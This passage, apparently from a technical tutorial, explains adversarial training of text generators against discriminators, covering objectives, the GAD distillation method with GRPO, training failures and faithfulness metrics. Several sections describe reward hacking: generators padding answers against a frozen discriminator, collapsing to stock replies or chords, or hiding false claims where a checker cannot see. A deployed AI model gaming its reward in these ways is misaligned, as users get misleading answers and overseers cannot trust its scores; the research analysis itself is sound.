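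Another of Arjovsky and Bottou's objections is weaker than it looks. They show that, with the best discriminator, the non-saturating gradient lowers KL(generated‖reference) − 2 JSD, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the mean of log(q/p) over generated examples. The minus sign seems to push the two distributions apart. In *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) show that, up to a constant factor, training minimises KL(mixture‖reference), where the mixture is half reference and half generated. Expanding the logarithms shows that twice this quantity equals Arjovsky and Bottou's expression. Their expression is therefore never negative and reaches zero only when the distributions match, so the minus sign does not push them apart.

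This divergence penalises producing answers unlike the references more than it penalises omitting some of the reference answers. Shannon and colleagues think this helps explain why such generators often produce good but unvaried images. A shop could accept less variety, since a customer needs only one correct answer, unless the generator always gives a stock reply that suits every product.

The Wasserstein objective still has the practical advantage that its loss tracks training progress. Arjovsky and colleagues found that this loss fell as the generated images improved and stayed flat when training failed, while the estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence often stayed near 0.69 even as the images got better. They warn against using the Wasserstein loss to compare models with different discriminators, because the loss is scaled by a factor that depends on the discriminator.

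### How much of the benefit comes from the slope limit

The strongest early evidence for the Wasserstein objective is a test of 200 randomly chosen network designs. Gulrajani and colleagues trained each design once with the standard GAN objective and once with the Wasserstein objective and gradient penalty, and counted a run as successful if its images passed a threshold on an automatic quality score. With a threshold of 5, 42 designs succeeded with the standard objective and 189 with the Wasserstein objective. With a threshold of 7, the counts were 6 and 109.

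This is a large difference in reliability, but the test changed the loss, the penalty and the optimiser settings together. The two methods produced images of similar quality on designs that suited both.

Fedus and colleagues added the gradient penalty to the non-saturating loss instead of the Wasserstein loss. The penalty stabilised training and improved results on both artificial and real data, although the theory behind it concerns only the Wasserstein distance. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) also finds that the vanilla objective behaves well once the discriminator's slope is limited.

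Qin, Mitra and Wonka (2018) explain in *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* that a slope limit keeps the scores in a narrow range, where almost any smooth loss is close to a straight line. For example, if the score s stays between −0.05 and 0.05, the gradient of the non-saturating loss varies only between about 0.49 and 0.51. The Wasserstein loss is already a straight line, so within this range the two gradients differ mainly by a factor of two, which adjusting the learning rate can compensate for.

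Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, find that the loss in Wasserstein GAN training is a poor estimate of the Wasserstein distance, and that methods that estimate the distance more accurately produce worse images. They attribute the success of the gradient-penalty version to the limit on the discriminator and to well-chosen settings.

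Neither objective guarantees that training will converge. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analyses a very simple game in which training with the non-saturating loss circles the solution and approaches it only at a logarithmic rate. For the Wasserstein objective, *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that if the discriminator's slope is not zero at the real data, it keeps pushing the generator even after the generator has matched the data. The usual gradient penalty doesn't prevent this, because it pulls the slope towards 1 rather than 0.

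One remedy is to penalise the discriminator's slope at the real examples, which pulls it towards 0. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) combines this zero-centred penalty with the Wasserstein objective. Its discriminator scores simulated market activity, and the generator receives only these scores because no gradient can pass back through the simulated exchange. Limiting the slope is evidently still useful in this setting. Work on large language models often uses neither objective. For example, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains its discriminator to score a teacher's answer above the student's.

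For a new system, the evidence favours first choosing how to limit the discriminator's slope, and treating the choice of objective as secondary. The non-saturating loss with a gradient penalty is a reasonable baseline to compare with the Wasserstein version.

### What changes when the data are words

The parallel-lines argument concerns points that can lie arbitrarily close together without touching. Written answers differ because a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so it could in principle produce any reference answer. The two distributions then overlap, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is below log 2.

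The Jensen-Shannon divergence also falls as the generator gradually improves. If the generator says yes for 60% of the small kettles, where the right answer is no, the divergence for those kettles is about 0.27. If it says yes for 30% of them, the divergence is about 0.12. Arjovsky and colleagues, who proposed the Wasserstein objective, note that on a finite set the same sequences of distributions converge under both this divergence and the Wasserstein distance. Answers of limited length from a fixed vocabulary form a finite set.

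The argument applies again when the discriminator receives vectors instead of words. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a small model that produced all 32 characters of a short text at once. In the real text, each character was a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For each character, the generator output a list of probabilities, such as 0.9 for one letter and 0.1 for another. A vanilla discriminator can reject every generated text because it contains fractions, without learning anything about spelling. Gulrajani and colleagues got recognisable but badly misspelled text with the Wasserstein objective. They could not get comparable results with the vanilla objective, though they don't claim that this is impossible.

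A developer can also give correct and generated solutions the same form, so that the discriminator cannot tell them apart by form alone. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) train models to solve mazes, chess puzzles and Sudoku against a Wasserstein discriminator that receives both the puzzle and the proposed solution. They add noise to the correct solutions and convert them into probabilities to match the form of the models' solutions. Their discriminator still uses the older method of weight clipping. The models improved, and the softened solutions alone did not account for the gain.

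PAAG's reference and generated vectors come from different networks and may occupy separate regions, so it is closer to the character model than to a discriminator that takes words as input. This gave Gao and colleagues some reason to worry about saturation. They report slightly better word overlap with the Wasserstein objective but don't specify whether their vanilla generator used the minimax or the non-saturating loss.

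### PAAG's loss can fall without limit

The loss that Gao and colleagues print has a separate term for each of PAAG's two kinds of negative example, the generated answers and those written without facts. Leaving out the averaging over words, it is

loss = D(no-facts) + D(generated) − D(reference) + penalty

This differs from the Wasserstein loss above because it contains two negatives and one positive, each at full weight. Every PAAG score includes the same trainable bias b. Suppose training lowers b by an amount t. Each of the three scores falls by t, so the loss changes by

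−t − t + t = −t

The penalty depends only on the slope of D, which doesn't change when a constant b is added to D. Lowering b can therefore reduce the discriminator's loss without limit while making it no better at telling answers apart.

If the no-facts answer scores 0.2, the generated answer 0.5 and the reference 1.1, the loss without the penalty is −0.4. Lowering b by 100 changes the scores to −99.8, −99.5 and −98.9, and the loss to −100.4, but the reference still scores 0.6 above the generated answer.

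The gradient on b is always 1, so every update lowers b. Gao and colleagues used the Adagrad optimiser with a learning rate of 0.1. Under a constant gradient, its step at update n is about 0.1/√n, so b would fall by about 20 over 10,000 updates.

The drift doesn't change the generator's updates. The generator's loss includes −D(generated), and lowering b by t only adds the constant t to that term, which has no gradient. But a developer can no longer judge training from the loss curve, because PAAG's discriminator loss would fall steadily even if the discriminator had stopped learning.

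Giving each negative half the weight repairs this:

loss = ½ D(no-facts) + ½ D(generated) − D(reference) + penalty

Lowering b by t now changes the loss by −t/2 − t/2 + t, which is zero. The formula again compares the references with one distribution, an even mixture of the two kinds of negative. Reed and colleagues used the same weights for their two kinds of negative.

Another possible repair comes from *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), which adds 0.001 times the average squared score of the real examples to the loss to keep scores from drifting. In a balanced loss, this term is enough to hold the scores near zero. In PAAG's unbalanced loss, the scores would keep falling until the average reference score reached −500, where the term's pull equals the push on b. Halving the weights is the better repair, and the small term can then keep the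 scores from drifting.

The printed loss has a second problem that halving does not fix. PAAG applies the gradient penalty only at points sampled on lines between generated and reference answers. If the no-facts answers lie far from these lines, nothing limits the discriminator's slope around them, and it can lower their scores indefinitely. Also sampling points on lines between the reference and no-facts answers would fix this. Both problems follow from the printed formula, and the code that Gao and colleagues ran may have differed from it.

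### Whether a limited slope can respect a small difference in facts

The slope limit makes training steadier, but it may also make the discriminator less sensitive to facts. The limit bounds the difference between two answers' scores by the distance between their vectors, and that distance may have little to do with which answer is true.

Suppose the encoder, the network that turns words into vectors, places "1.7 litres" and "2 litres" 0.05 apart because they appear in similar sentences. A 1-Lipschitz discriminator can then give them scores that differ by at most 0.05. If "No, it holds 1.7 litres" and "Nope, only 1.7" are 3 apart, the discriminator's scores for these two correct answers can differ by up to 3. The generator could therefore raise its score far more by changing its style than by correcting the capacity.

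An unrestricted vanilla discriminator has no such ceiling. It could give the right capacity a probability of 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01, but its logit would need an average slope of about 184 over a distance of 0.05. The penalty is meant to prevent slopes that steep.

A good reply to this objection is that the encoder is trainable, so training can move the vectors for the two capacities apart. PAAG measures the slope with respect to vectors from the generator's own network. That network has to produce different words for "1.7" and "2", so its training already favors separating their vectors. If the vectors end up 5 units apart, the maximum score difference rises to 5.

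The effect of the gradient penalty depends on where the developer applies it. If it measures the slope with respect to fixed word vectors, before the encoder, it limits the encoder and the discriminator together, so moving the representations of the capacities apart inside the encoder doesn't help. If the developer applies it after the encoder, training might enlarge all the distances between the encoder's outputs, and the penalty would then restrict very little.

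A small difference may also be enough if the generator's training uses only the ranking of several answers to the same question. But the ranking has to reflect the capacity, and a larger difference in style can still reverse it.

This argument is based on the definition and invented distances, not on measurements. A developer can test it by changing only the capacity in a correct answer and comparing the drop in score with the change in score when a correct answer is reworded.

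Stanczuk and colleagues found a related problem in images, where the Wasserstein distance depends on pixel differences. By this measure, a batch of real images was on average further from the data than a batch of blurry averages. A distance between answer vectors could mislead in the same way if it weights wording more heavily than facts.

### Neither distance is a distance from the truth

Both objectives compare generated answers with reference answers. If some of the references are wrong, a generator can bring the distance between them to zero only by being wrong as often as the references are.

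Suppose that for the small kettles 10% of the reference answers are mistakenly "yes". A generator that outputs "yes" for a random 10% of these customers matches the references exactly, so both distances are zero. A generator that always outputs the correct "no" has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.04 and, if "yes" and "no" are one unit apart, a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. Under either objective, further training would push the correct generator towards giving some customers the wrong answer.

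## Training the generator against the discriminator

Training the generator with the discriminator's score requires a way to calculate which changes to the generator would raise that score. This is straightforward for images. Making one pixel slightly darker changes the score slightly, so calculus can be used to find how each of the generator's parameters affects the score.

With text, the trace stops where the program chooses a word. Suppose the generator has written "No, it holds" and now gives "1.7" a probability of 0.4 and "2" a probability of 0.6. The program draws one of them at random and passes it to the discriminator. If training raises the probability of "1.7" from 0.4 to 0.401, the draw will almost always give the same word as before, so the score will stay the same. In the rare cases where the word changes, the score will jump. Because the score changes only in jumps, it has no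 useful gradient.

A developer can avoid this problem by having the discriminator score the generator's internal vectors, by replacing each chosen word with a blend of words, or by using the discriminator's score as a reward for a complete answer.

### Scoring hidden states

PAAG avoids the words altogether. Its generator is a recurrent network, which keeps a vector called the hidden state and updates it after every word. Gao and colleagues pass these hidden states to the discriminator and subtract its score from the ordinary likelihood loss:

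generator's loss = likelihood loss − D(hidden states)

Every step from the generator's parameters to the score is now smooth, so ordinary gradient descent works. The training signal is also detailed, because the gradient specifies how to change each number in each hidden state.

The weakness is that a better score for the hidden states may not change the words customers read. For example, an update might raise the probability of "1.7" from 0.4 to 0.45 and improve the score, while "2" remains the likelier word and still appears in the answer.

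The discriminator may also never score the full answers that the generator would write on its own. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, the decoder receives the previous word of the reference answer at each step, which is normal in likelihood training. If their program does the same when it trains the discriminator, the "generated" hidden states come from a generator that receives the reference answer word by word. It would predict what follows "No, it holds" even if it would have begun its own answer with "Yes", so the discriminator would never score "Yes, two litres is fine" as a whole.

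### Blending words

The Gumbel-softmax method keeps the random choice but softens it. It adds random noise g to the log-probability of each word. Picking the word with the highest total would be the same as drawing a word at random in the usual way. Instead, the method gives every word a weight:

weight of a word = exp((log p + g) / T) / (sum of the same expression over all words)

T is a setting called the temperature. If the noise is 0.9 for "1.7" and 0.1 for "2", the totals are about −0.02 for "1.7" and −0.41 for "2". The weights are then 0.60 and 0.40 when T is 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 when T is 0.1. The discriminator receives the weighted average of the two words' vectors, which changes smoothly with the generator's probabilities.

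The temperature is hard to set. At a high temperature, the output can be a blend such as 60% "1.7" and 40% "2". No reference answer contains a blend, so the discriminator can reject it for that alone, just as it could reject fractions in the character model of Gulrajani and colleagues. At a low temperature, the blend is close to a real word, but its weights hardly change with most small changes in the probabilities, which was the original obstacle.

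### Treating the score as a reward

A policy gradient needs no slope through the word choice. The program samples complete answers, obtains a score for each, and makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The average reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability p times its reward. Only p depends on the generator's parameters, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. This gives

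gradient of the average reward = average over sampled answers of (reward × gradient of log p)

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which likelihood training already computes, and the discriminator only has to supply a number.

Suppose the generator answers "yes" to the kettle question with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and the discriminator gives "yes" a reward of 0.1 and "no" a reward of 0.8. Let θ be a parameter that makes "no" more likely as it increases. The gradient of log p with respect to θ is 0.6 for a sampled "no" and −0.4 for a sampled "yes". Multiplying by the rewards gives 0.48 and −0.04, and the average is 0.4 × 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.168. Training therefore makes "no" more likely on average, but an update from a single sampled "yes" makes "yes" more likely, because its reward is low but still positive.

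Subtracting the average reward, here 0.38, largely fixes this. The two products become 0.252 and 0.112. Their average is still 0.168, but both now make "no" more likely. Researchers call the subtracted number a baseline.

The method is still coarse because the discriminator gives one score to the whole answer, so "litres" receives as much credit as "1.7". Only averaging over many answers can show which word was responsible for the score.

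### The disappointing record up to 2020

The text generators SeqGAN (2017) and RelGAN (2019) used policy gradients and the Gumbel-softmax, respectively. In *The Detection of Distributional Discrepancy for Text Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested whether adversarial training had brought either system's text closer to human text. They froze the generator and trained a new discriminator to separate generated sentences from real ones. They measured distance as this discriminator's accuracy minus its error rate, which is 0 when the discriminator can only guess and 1 when it is always right.

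The test sentences were image captions of about 11 words and news sentences of about 20. After likelihood training alone, the distance for SeqGAN's captions was 0.42. After updates based on a well-trained discriminator's scores, it rose to between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on how many generated sentences the update used. For news, the distance rose from 0.57 to 0.67 or 0.68. Chen and colleagues also tried updating the generator on only the sentences with high scores, or only those with low scores, but no version reduced the distance below its starting value. More rounds of adversarial training did not help SeqGAN or RelGAN either.

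Other researchers had similar results. Chen and colleagues cite two comparisons in which a well-tuned likelihood model beat the GANs when both quality and variety were measured, and a third in which GANs trained from scratch only matched the likelihood model.

In these experiments the discriminator could tell generated text from real text quite well, but training on its scores failed to make the generator's sentences better. This may be partly because a policy gradient can reinforce only answers that the generator already produces sometimes, and these generators seldom wrote a good sentence. They were small networks with vocabularies of about 5,000 words. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, also note that earlier attempts to use GANs for text were limited to small models. The old results are therefore weak evidence about a modern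 language model, which is already fluent when this training starts. The experiments also used standalone sentences, which had no source facts to contradict.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation, step by step

In November 2025, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, applied the method to large language models and called it Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. The paper's main teacher is GPT-5-Chat, and anyone can buy its answers but not see its internal probabilities. The student is the generator, and the teacher's answers are the reference answers.

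1. **Collect reference answers.** The teacher answers 200,000 prompts. In a shop, each prompt would contain a listing and a customer's question.
2. **Warm up both models.** The generator goes through the teacher's answers once with the usual likelihood loss. The discriminator starts as a copy of the generator with an extra output that turns its last hidden state into a single number. It learns to score the teacher's answers above the generator's.
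3. **Sample.** The generator writes eight answers to each prompt.
4. **Score.** The discriminator reads the prompt with each answer, and its score becomes the reward.
5. **Update the generator.** A policy-gradient method called GRPO makes the answers with above-average scores more probable.
6. **Update the discriminator.** The program pairs each of the eight answers with the teacher's answer to the same prompt and lowers the loss −log σ(D(teacher) − D(generated)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
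7. **Repeat from step 3 with new answers.** GAD goes through the prompts twice in this way, which takes about 1,600 updates.

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It takes its baseline from the group of answers to the same prompt, so it needs no extra network to predict the average reward. The result is the advantage of each answer:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

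GRPO also limits how far a single update can change an answer's probability and adds a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Training a 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors. *SODA* (2026) argues that maintaining a second network and sampling several answers to every prompt takes too many resources, and proposes a simpler method. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids the second network by training a single language model both to answer questions and to pick out the expert's answer from a pair. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker, and the method also needed more steps.

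### One GRPO update for the kettle

Suppose the generator writes four answers instead of eight, to keep the arithmetic short. The discriminator has learned from the reference answers to score cheerful replies higher, and it gives the wrong answer its highest score.

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| "No, it holds 1.5 litres." | 0.3 | −0.73 |
| "No, it holds 1.7 litres." | 0.6 | 0.37 |
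| "Yes, two litres is fine." | 0.9 | 1.46 |

The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.274, so the advantage of the last answer is 0.4/0.274, or about 1.46. Training therefore pushes up the probability of this false answer four times as strongly as that of the correct one.

Suppose these are the only possible answers and each starts with a probability of 25%. One gradient step of size 1 on their logits changes the probabilities to about 18%, 20%, 27% and 35%. The correct answer gains a little, but only because two of the other answers scored worse.

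This gain soon reverses, because the false answer raises the group's average as it becomes more common. If the next group contains the false answer twice, along with the correct answer and "No, it holds 1.5 litres", the scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.675, and the correct answer now has an advantage of about −0.30. Training therefore makes the correct answer less likely, although its score from the discriminator has not changed.

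If the discriminator had given the correct answer a score of 0.9, the same arithmetic would have favoured that answer. GRPO trains the generator to produce whatever the discriminator scores highly, so any check on the facts has to come from the discriminator or from another reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. Scores of 0.502, 0.503, 0.506 and 0.509 produce the same advantages as those in the table, even though they barely differ. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) found that, throughout training, about 8.5% of GAD's groups had a score spread below 0.15 and about 15% had one below 0.25. The paper's own correction kept the share under 2%. Cai and colleagues leave out the division. The advantages in the table would then be −0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and a group with nearly equal scores would have almost no effect.

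### What GAD improved

GAD's developers compared it with likelihood training on the same teacher's answers. GPT-4o graded the results on 500 held-out prompts from real chatbot conversations, on a scale where the teacher scored 51.7:

| Student | Before training | Likelihood training | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
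| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The gains over likelihood training are small but consistent. In almost all comparisons, human annotators also preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time.

These scores measure general answer quality, not faithfulness. The grading prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail for GPT-4o to consider, but not whether each claim agreed with a supplied document. An answer could gain marks for detail by adding claims that a listing doesn't support.

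Warming up both the generator and the discriminator improved the score. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the full method scored 50.8. Without the generator's warm-up it scored 49.7, probably because the discriminator could tell the two models' answers apart too easily at the start. Without the discriminator's warm-up it scored 49.0, slightly below plain likelihood training. In that run, the untrained discriminator's scores gave the generator little to learn from.

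The pairwise loss in step 6 also helped. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with it and 47.9 with the cross-entropy loss, which is the discriminator's half of the vanilla objective and trains it to label each answer separately as real or generated. The pairwise loss likely works better because GRPO compares answers only within a group, and this loss trains the discriminator to make the same kind of comparison. The discriminator doesn't have to score an answer about kettles and an answer about dresses on the same scale. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the pairwise loss, so this loss also avoids the downward drift in PAAG's loss.

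Cai and colleagues found a similar benefit from letting their model compare each answer with the expert's. When it had to judge each answer alone, the rewards varied much more during training. The model could also declare a tie, and removing that option lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 41.3% to 38.6%.

### Signs that training has failed

The reward curve is a poor measure of progress, unlike the loss in ordinary training, because the discriminator changes too. A flat curve may mean that both models are improving at the same rate or that neither is learning. A rising curve may mean that the answers are getting better or that the generator has found a trick the discriminator hasn't yet learned to reject. The developer therefore has to read the answers as well.

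| Failure | Visible signs | Remedies to try |
|---|---|---|
| The discriminator gets ahead too early | It identifies nearly every new answer, and the generator's scores stop rising | Warm-up, models of equal size, an update gate |
| Cycling | Scores rise and fall in waves, and old phrases return | A replay buffer, averaged copies |
| Mode collapse | Different products get the same reply, or all the samples for a question are alike | Continued discriminator updates, negatives with the wrong listing, a bonus for variety |
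| Growing answers | Average length climbs away from that of the reference answers | Continued discriminator updates, a length limit, hiding length from the discriminator |

### When the discriminator gets ahead

*SODA* describes GAD as needing a balanced discriminator, because one that is too strong saturates the reward and one that is too weak gives uninformative feedback. Saturation applies less directly to GAD than to an image GAN, because policy-gradient training doesn't use the discriminator's gradient and GRPO rescales the scores anyway. But rescaling can't add information that the scores lack. If the discriminator rejects all eight answers because they share a stiff opening phrase, the small differences left between their scores may have nothing to do with the kettle.

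A larger discriminator is not always better. Pairing GAD's 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8.

An update gate pauses the discriminator's training so that it doesn't improve much faster than the generator. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used one in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* to train a model that plays chords along with a live melody. For the first 200 steps, they updated the discriminator once for every five updates of the generator. After that, they updated it only when its average reward over the last three generator updates was above 1.0.

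The reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the chords come from the training data. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Discriminator training therefore pauses until the generator's chords pass as real fairly often, resumes until the discriminator can distinguish the new chords from real ones, and then pauses again. In a run of 1,000 generator updates, the discriminator was updated only 67 times, 40 of them in the first phase.

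While the gate is shut, the generator trains against a fixed discriminator and may learn to exploit it. Exploiting it raises the reward, and once the reward reaches the threshold, the gate opens and the discriminator trains again. This safeguard works only if the generator can reach the threshold.

### Cycling, replay buffers and averaged copies

A discriminator trained only on the latest answers can stop rejecting earlier ones. Suppose "We love ours!" scores well for every kettle, so the generator starts using it. The discriminator learns to reject it, and the generator switches to "Most kettles can do that." After many updates on this new reply, the discriminator no longer rejects the first one, so the generator can go back to it, and both models keep changing without the answers getting better.

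A replay buffer stores the generator's old answers so that they can be mixed into the discriminator's training. Cai and colleagues take half of the discriminator's examples from the current batch and half from all the answers the generator has written so far. When they removed the buffer, the discriminator's reward began to fluctuate sharply after about 300 steps. The discriminator eventually output a tie every time, which gave the generator no signal to learn from.

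*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the same kind of memory to GAD. In both methods, only the discriminator trains on old answers, because the generator's policy gradient needs samples from the current model.

The buffer also keeps correct answers that were labelled as negatives in training for longer, so a developer could leave out answers that match the listing. A buffer doesn't always stop the swings. In Cai and colleagues' poetry experiments, the rewards still went up and down, although the general trend was upwards.

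Averaged copies deal with the swings in another way. The program keeps a second copy of a model and moves it a small distance towards the current one after each update:

averaged parameter ← 0.99 × averaged parameter + 0.01 × current parameter

If a parameter swings between 0.4 and 0.6, its moving average settles near 0.5. The developer can release the averaged generator, or use an averaged discriminator for steadier rewards. Averaging is common in image generation, often with a decay factor of 0.999. That factor covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, which would be most of a GAD run, so a factor nearer 0.99 seems more sensible here. Averaging can smooth small swings around a good solution, but it can't repair a generator that has settled on a bad one.

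### Mode collapse

Mode collapse means that the generator produces only a few of the many answers it should. In a shop, this is harmful when the generator gives the same stock reply about every product, such as "Please check the size before you buy."

Once the generator collapses, it can stay collapsed. If all eight answers to a question are identical, they have the same score and every advantage is zero, so that question provides no training signal for GRPO.

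A discriminator that keeps learning works against this, because it can penalise a reply for being too common. In *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a model trained only to win comparisons judged by another language model wrote more than half of its stories in an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. By the formula p/(p + q), the best discriminator that looked only at tone would give an ominous story a probability of about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, of being human-written. The generator would then gain by writing in other tones.

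This pressure is weak when many of the reference answers are stock replies. *Meaningful Answer Generation of E-Commerce Question-Answering* (2020) reports that PAAG still tended to give safe answers despite its adversarial training.

### Answers that grow longer

The clearest case of reward hacking in the GAD experiments occurred with a frozen discriminator. The developers trained the discriminator for two passes on a fixed student's answers, froze it, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. No similar reward hacking appeared at any point in the run where the discriminator kept learning.

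*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports the same contrast. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens with a frozen discriminator, but only from 553 to 648 with one that kept learning. The paper also examined a simple frozen discriminator that used only an answer's length and topic. Its two length terms alone would score a 1,480-token answer about 2.4 higher than a 574-token one. The discriminator had learned that expert answers tended to be longer, but nothing in its training showed at what length an answer becomes too long. A discriminator that keeps learning soon receives very long answers labelled as generated, which removes most of the generator's incentive to write them.

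Continuing to train the discriminator doesn't always remove the problem. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs full stories, it still relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories swung widely. Training became steadier when they gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. In the kettle example, a program could reduce each answer to a list of its claims, such as "can boil two litres: yes". The list would have to be complete, or the generator could learn to put false claims in the parts the program left out, where the discriminator wouldn't see them.

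Answers also got longer in GAD's successful runs. On the main test, the 14-billion-parameter student's average answer grew from 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. The grading prompt included level of detail, so length may account for part of the improvement in score. The developers also chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. In a shop, each extra sentence about the kettle is another chance to contradict the listing.

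### Training against reward hacking in music

In their experiments with live music, Wu and colleagues added the discriminator to other rewards. They already had a reward for chords that fit the melody, but the model had learned to exploit it by repeating a few simple chords that go with almost anything. One musician said of an earlier system trained this way that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". A shop assistant could similarly exploit a reward for never contradicting a listing by always replying "I don't know".

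Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord, and variety as the effective number of different chord patterns. They tested the discriminator with GRPO and with PPO, an older method that uses a separate network to estimate the baseline.

| Training | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| PPO, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
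| PPO with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| GRPO, no discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 |
| Chords written by people | 0.727 | 27.9 |

With either method, the discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. The gain in variety persisted when Wu and colleagues repeated the PPO training from three random starting points. The gain in harmony was about as large as the variation between those runs, so it may be due to chance. Twelve experienced musicians who played with the systems found that the model trained with the discriminator adapted faster than the earlier system and gave them more control.

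The discriminator in these experiments received only the chords, so its reward reflected whether they resembled real music, not whether they suited the melody the musician was playing. Other rewards had to train the model to fit the melody. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight of the discriminator's reward, harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456. When they removed a set of simple rules, such as a penalty for invalid output, the model produced sequences that were not valid chords, even with the discriminator still in place.

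## Measuring whether answers agree with the facts

After training a generator against a discriminator, a developer needs to know whether the generator's answers contradict the listing less often than before. The discriminator's score can't show this, because the score depends on how the generator is writing at the time.

For the small kettles, the best vanilla discriminator's score for the correct answer, "no", falls as the generator improves. The score is about 0.71 for the careless generator, which answers correctly 40% of the time. If training raises that share to 90%, the score falls to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53. When the generator is always right, the score is 0.5.

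Mistakes in the reference answers make the discriminator's score a worse measure of faithfulness. If the generator repeats those mistakes at the same rate, the best discriminator gives 0.5 to true and false answers alike. The Wasserstein score has no fixed zero, so it can't measure faithfulness either. Training a fresh discriminator after adversarial training ends, as Chen and colleagues did, gives a steadier measurement, but it measures distance from the reference answers. Testing faithfulness requires a verifier, a checker that has not been trained against the generator.

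### Word overlap

BLEU calculates the share of an answer's words that appear in a reference answer, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and lowers the result if the answer is shorter than the reference. The kettle answers are so short that the calculation below uses only single words and two-word sequences.

Suppose the reference answer is "No, two litres is too much." The false answer "Yes, two litres is fine" shares with it three of its five words and two of its four pairs of adjacent words. The geometric mean of 0.6 and 0.5 is 0.55, and the penalty for being one word shorter than the reference lowers the score to 0.45. The true answer "No, it holds 1.7 litres" shares two words but no pairs, so it scores 0, the same as "I don't know".

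Even with a better-matched reference, a false answer can score higher than a true one. If the reference is "No, it holds 1.7 litres", the false answer "No, it holds 1.5 litres" scores 0.63 and the true answer "It only takes 1.7" scores 0.

*Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists the correlations between five overlap scores and human ratings of faithfulness in news summaries. BLEU's correlation was 0.10 and the highest of the five was 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

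### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. It compares the answer with the source, so the wording of the reference doesn't matter. Given the listing, it should mark "The kettle can boil two litres at once" as a contradiction. The developer has to write the claim as a full sentence or include the question, because a bare "Yes" doesn't state a claim the classifier can check.

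Early classifiers learned from pairs of single sentences. To apply them to longer texts, as Li and colleagues explain, researchers compared every sentence in the answer with every sentence in the source:

faithfulness = average, over the answer's sentences, of the highest support from any one source sentence

This misses support that is spread over two sentences. If a listing says in one sentence that the kettle fills five mugs and in another that each mug holds 340 millilitres, neither sentence alone shows that the kettle holds 1.7 litres.

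### Trained claim-checkers

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model trained for such cases on synthetic examples. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination, like the two about the mugs. It then writes a document that contains all of these sentences and so supports the claim. Next, it writes a second document with one of the sentences left out, and checks that the claim no longer follows. In another set of examples, the claims summarise parts of real documents, and a program deletes sentences from the documents one at a time.

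The largest version has 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 ordinary entailment examples. *MiniCheck* tests it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Results are given as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%. *MiniCheck* reports 74.7% for the new model, 75.3% for GPT-4 and 61.4% for a model of the same size trained only on entailment data. Checking the whole test set cost $0.24 with the new model and $107 with GPT-4.

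The checker gives only two verdicts, so it doesn't distinguish a contradiction from an unsupported addition. Neither verdict fits the answer "I don't know", because it makes no claim about the kettle.

### Checking claim by claim

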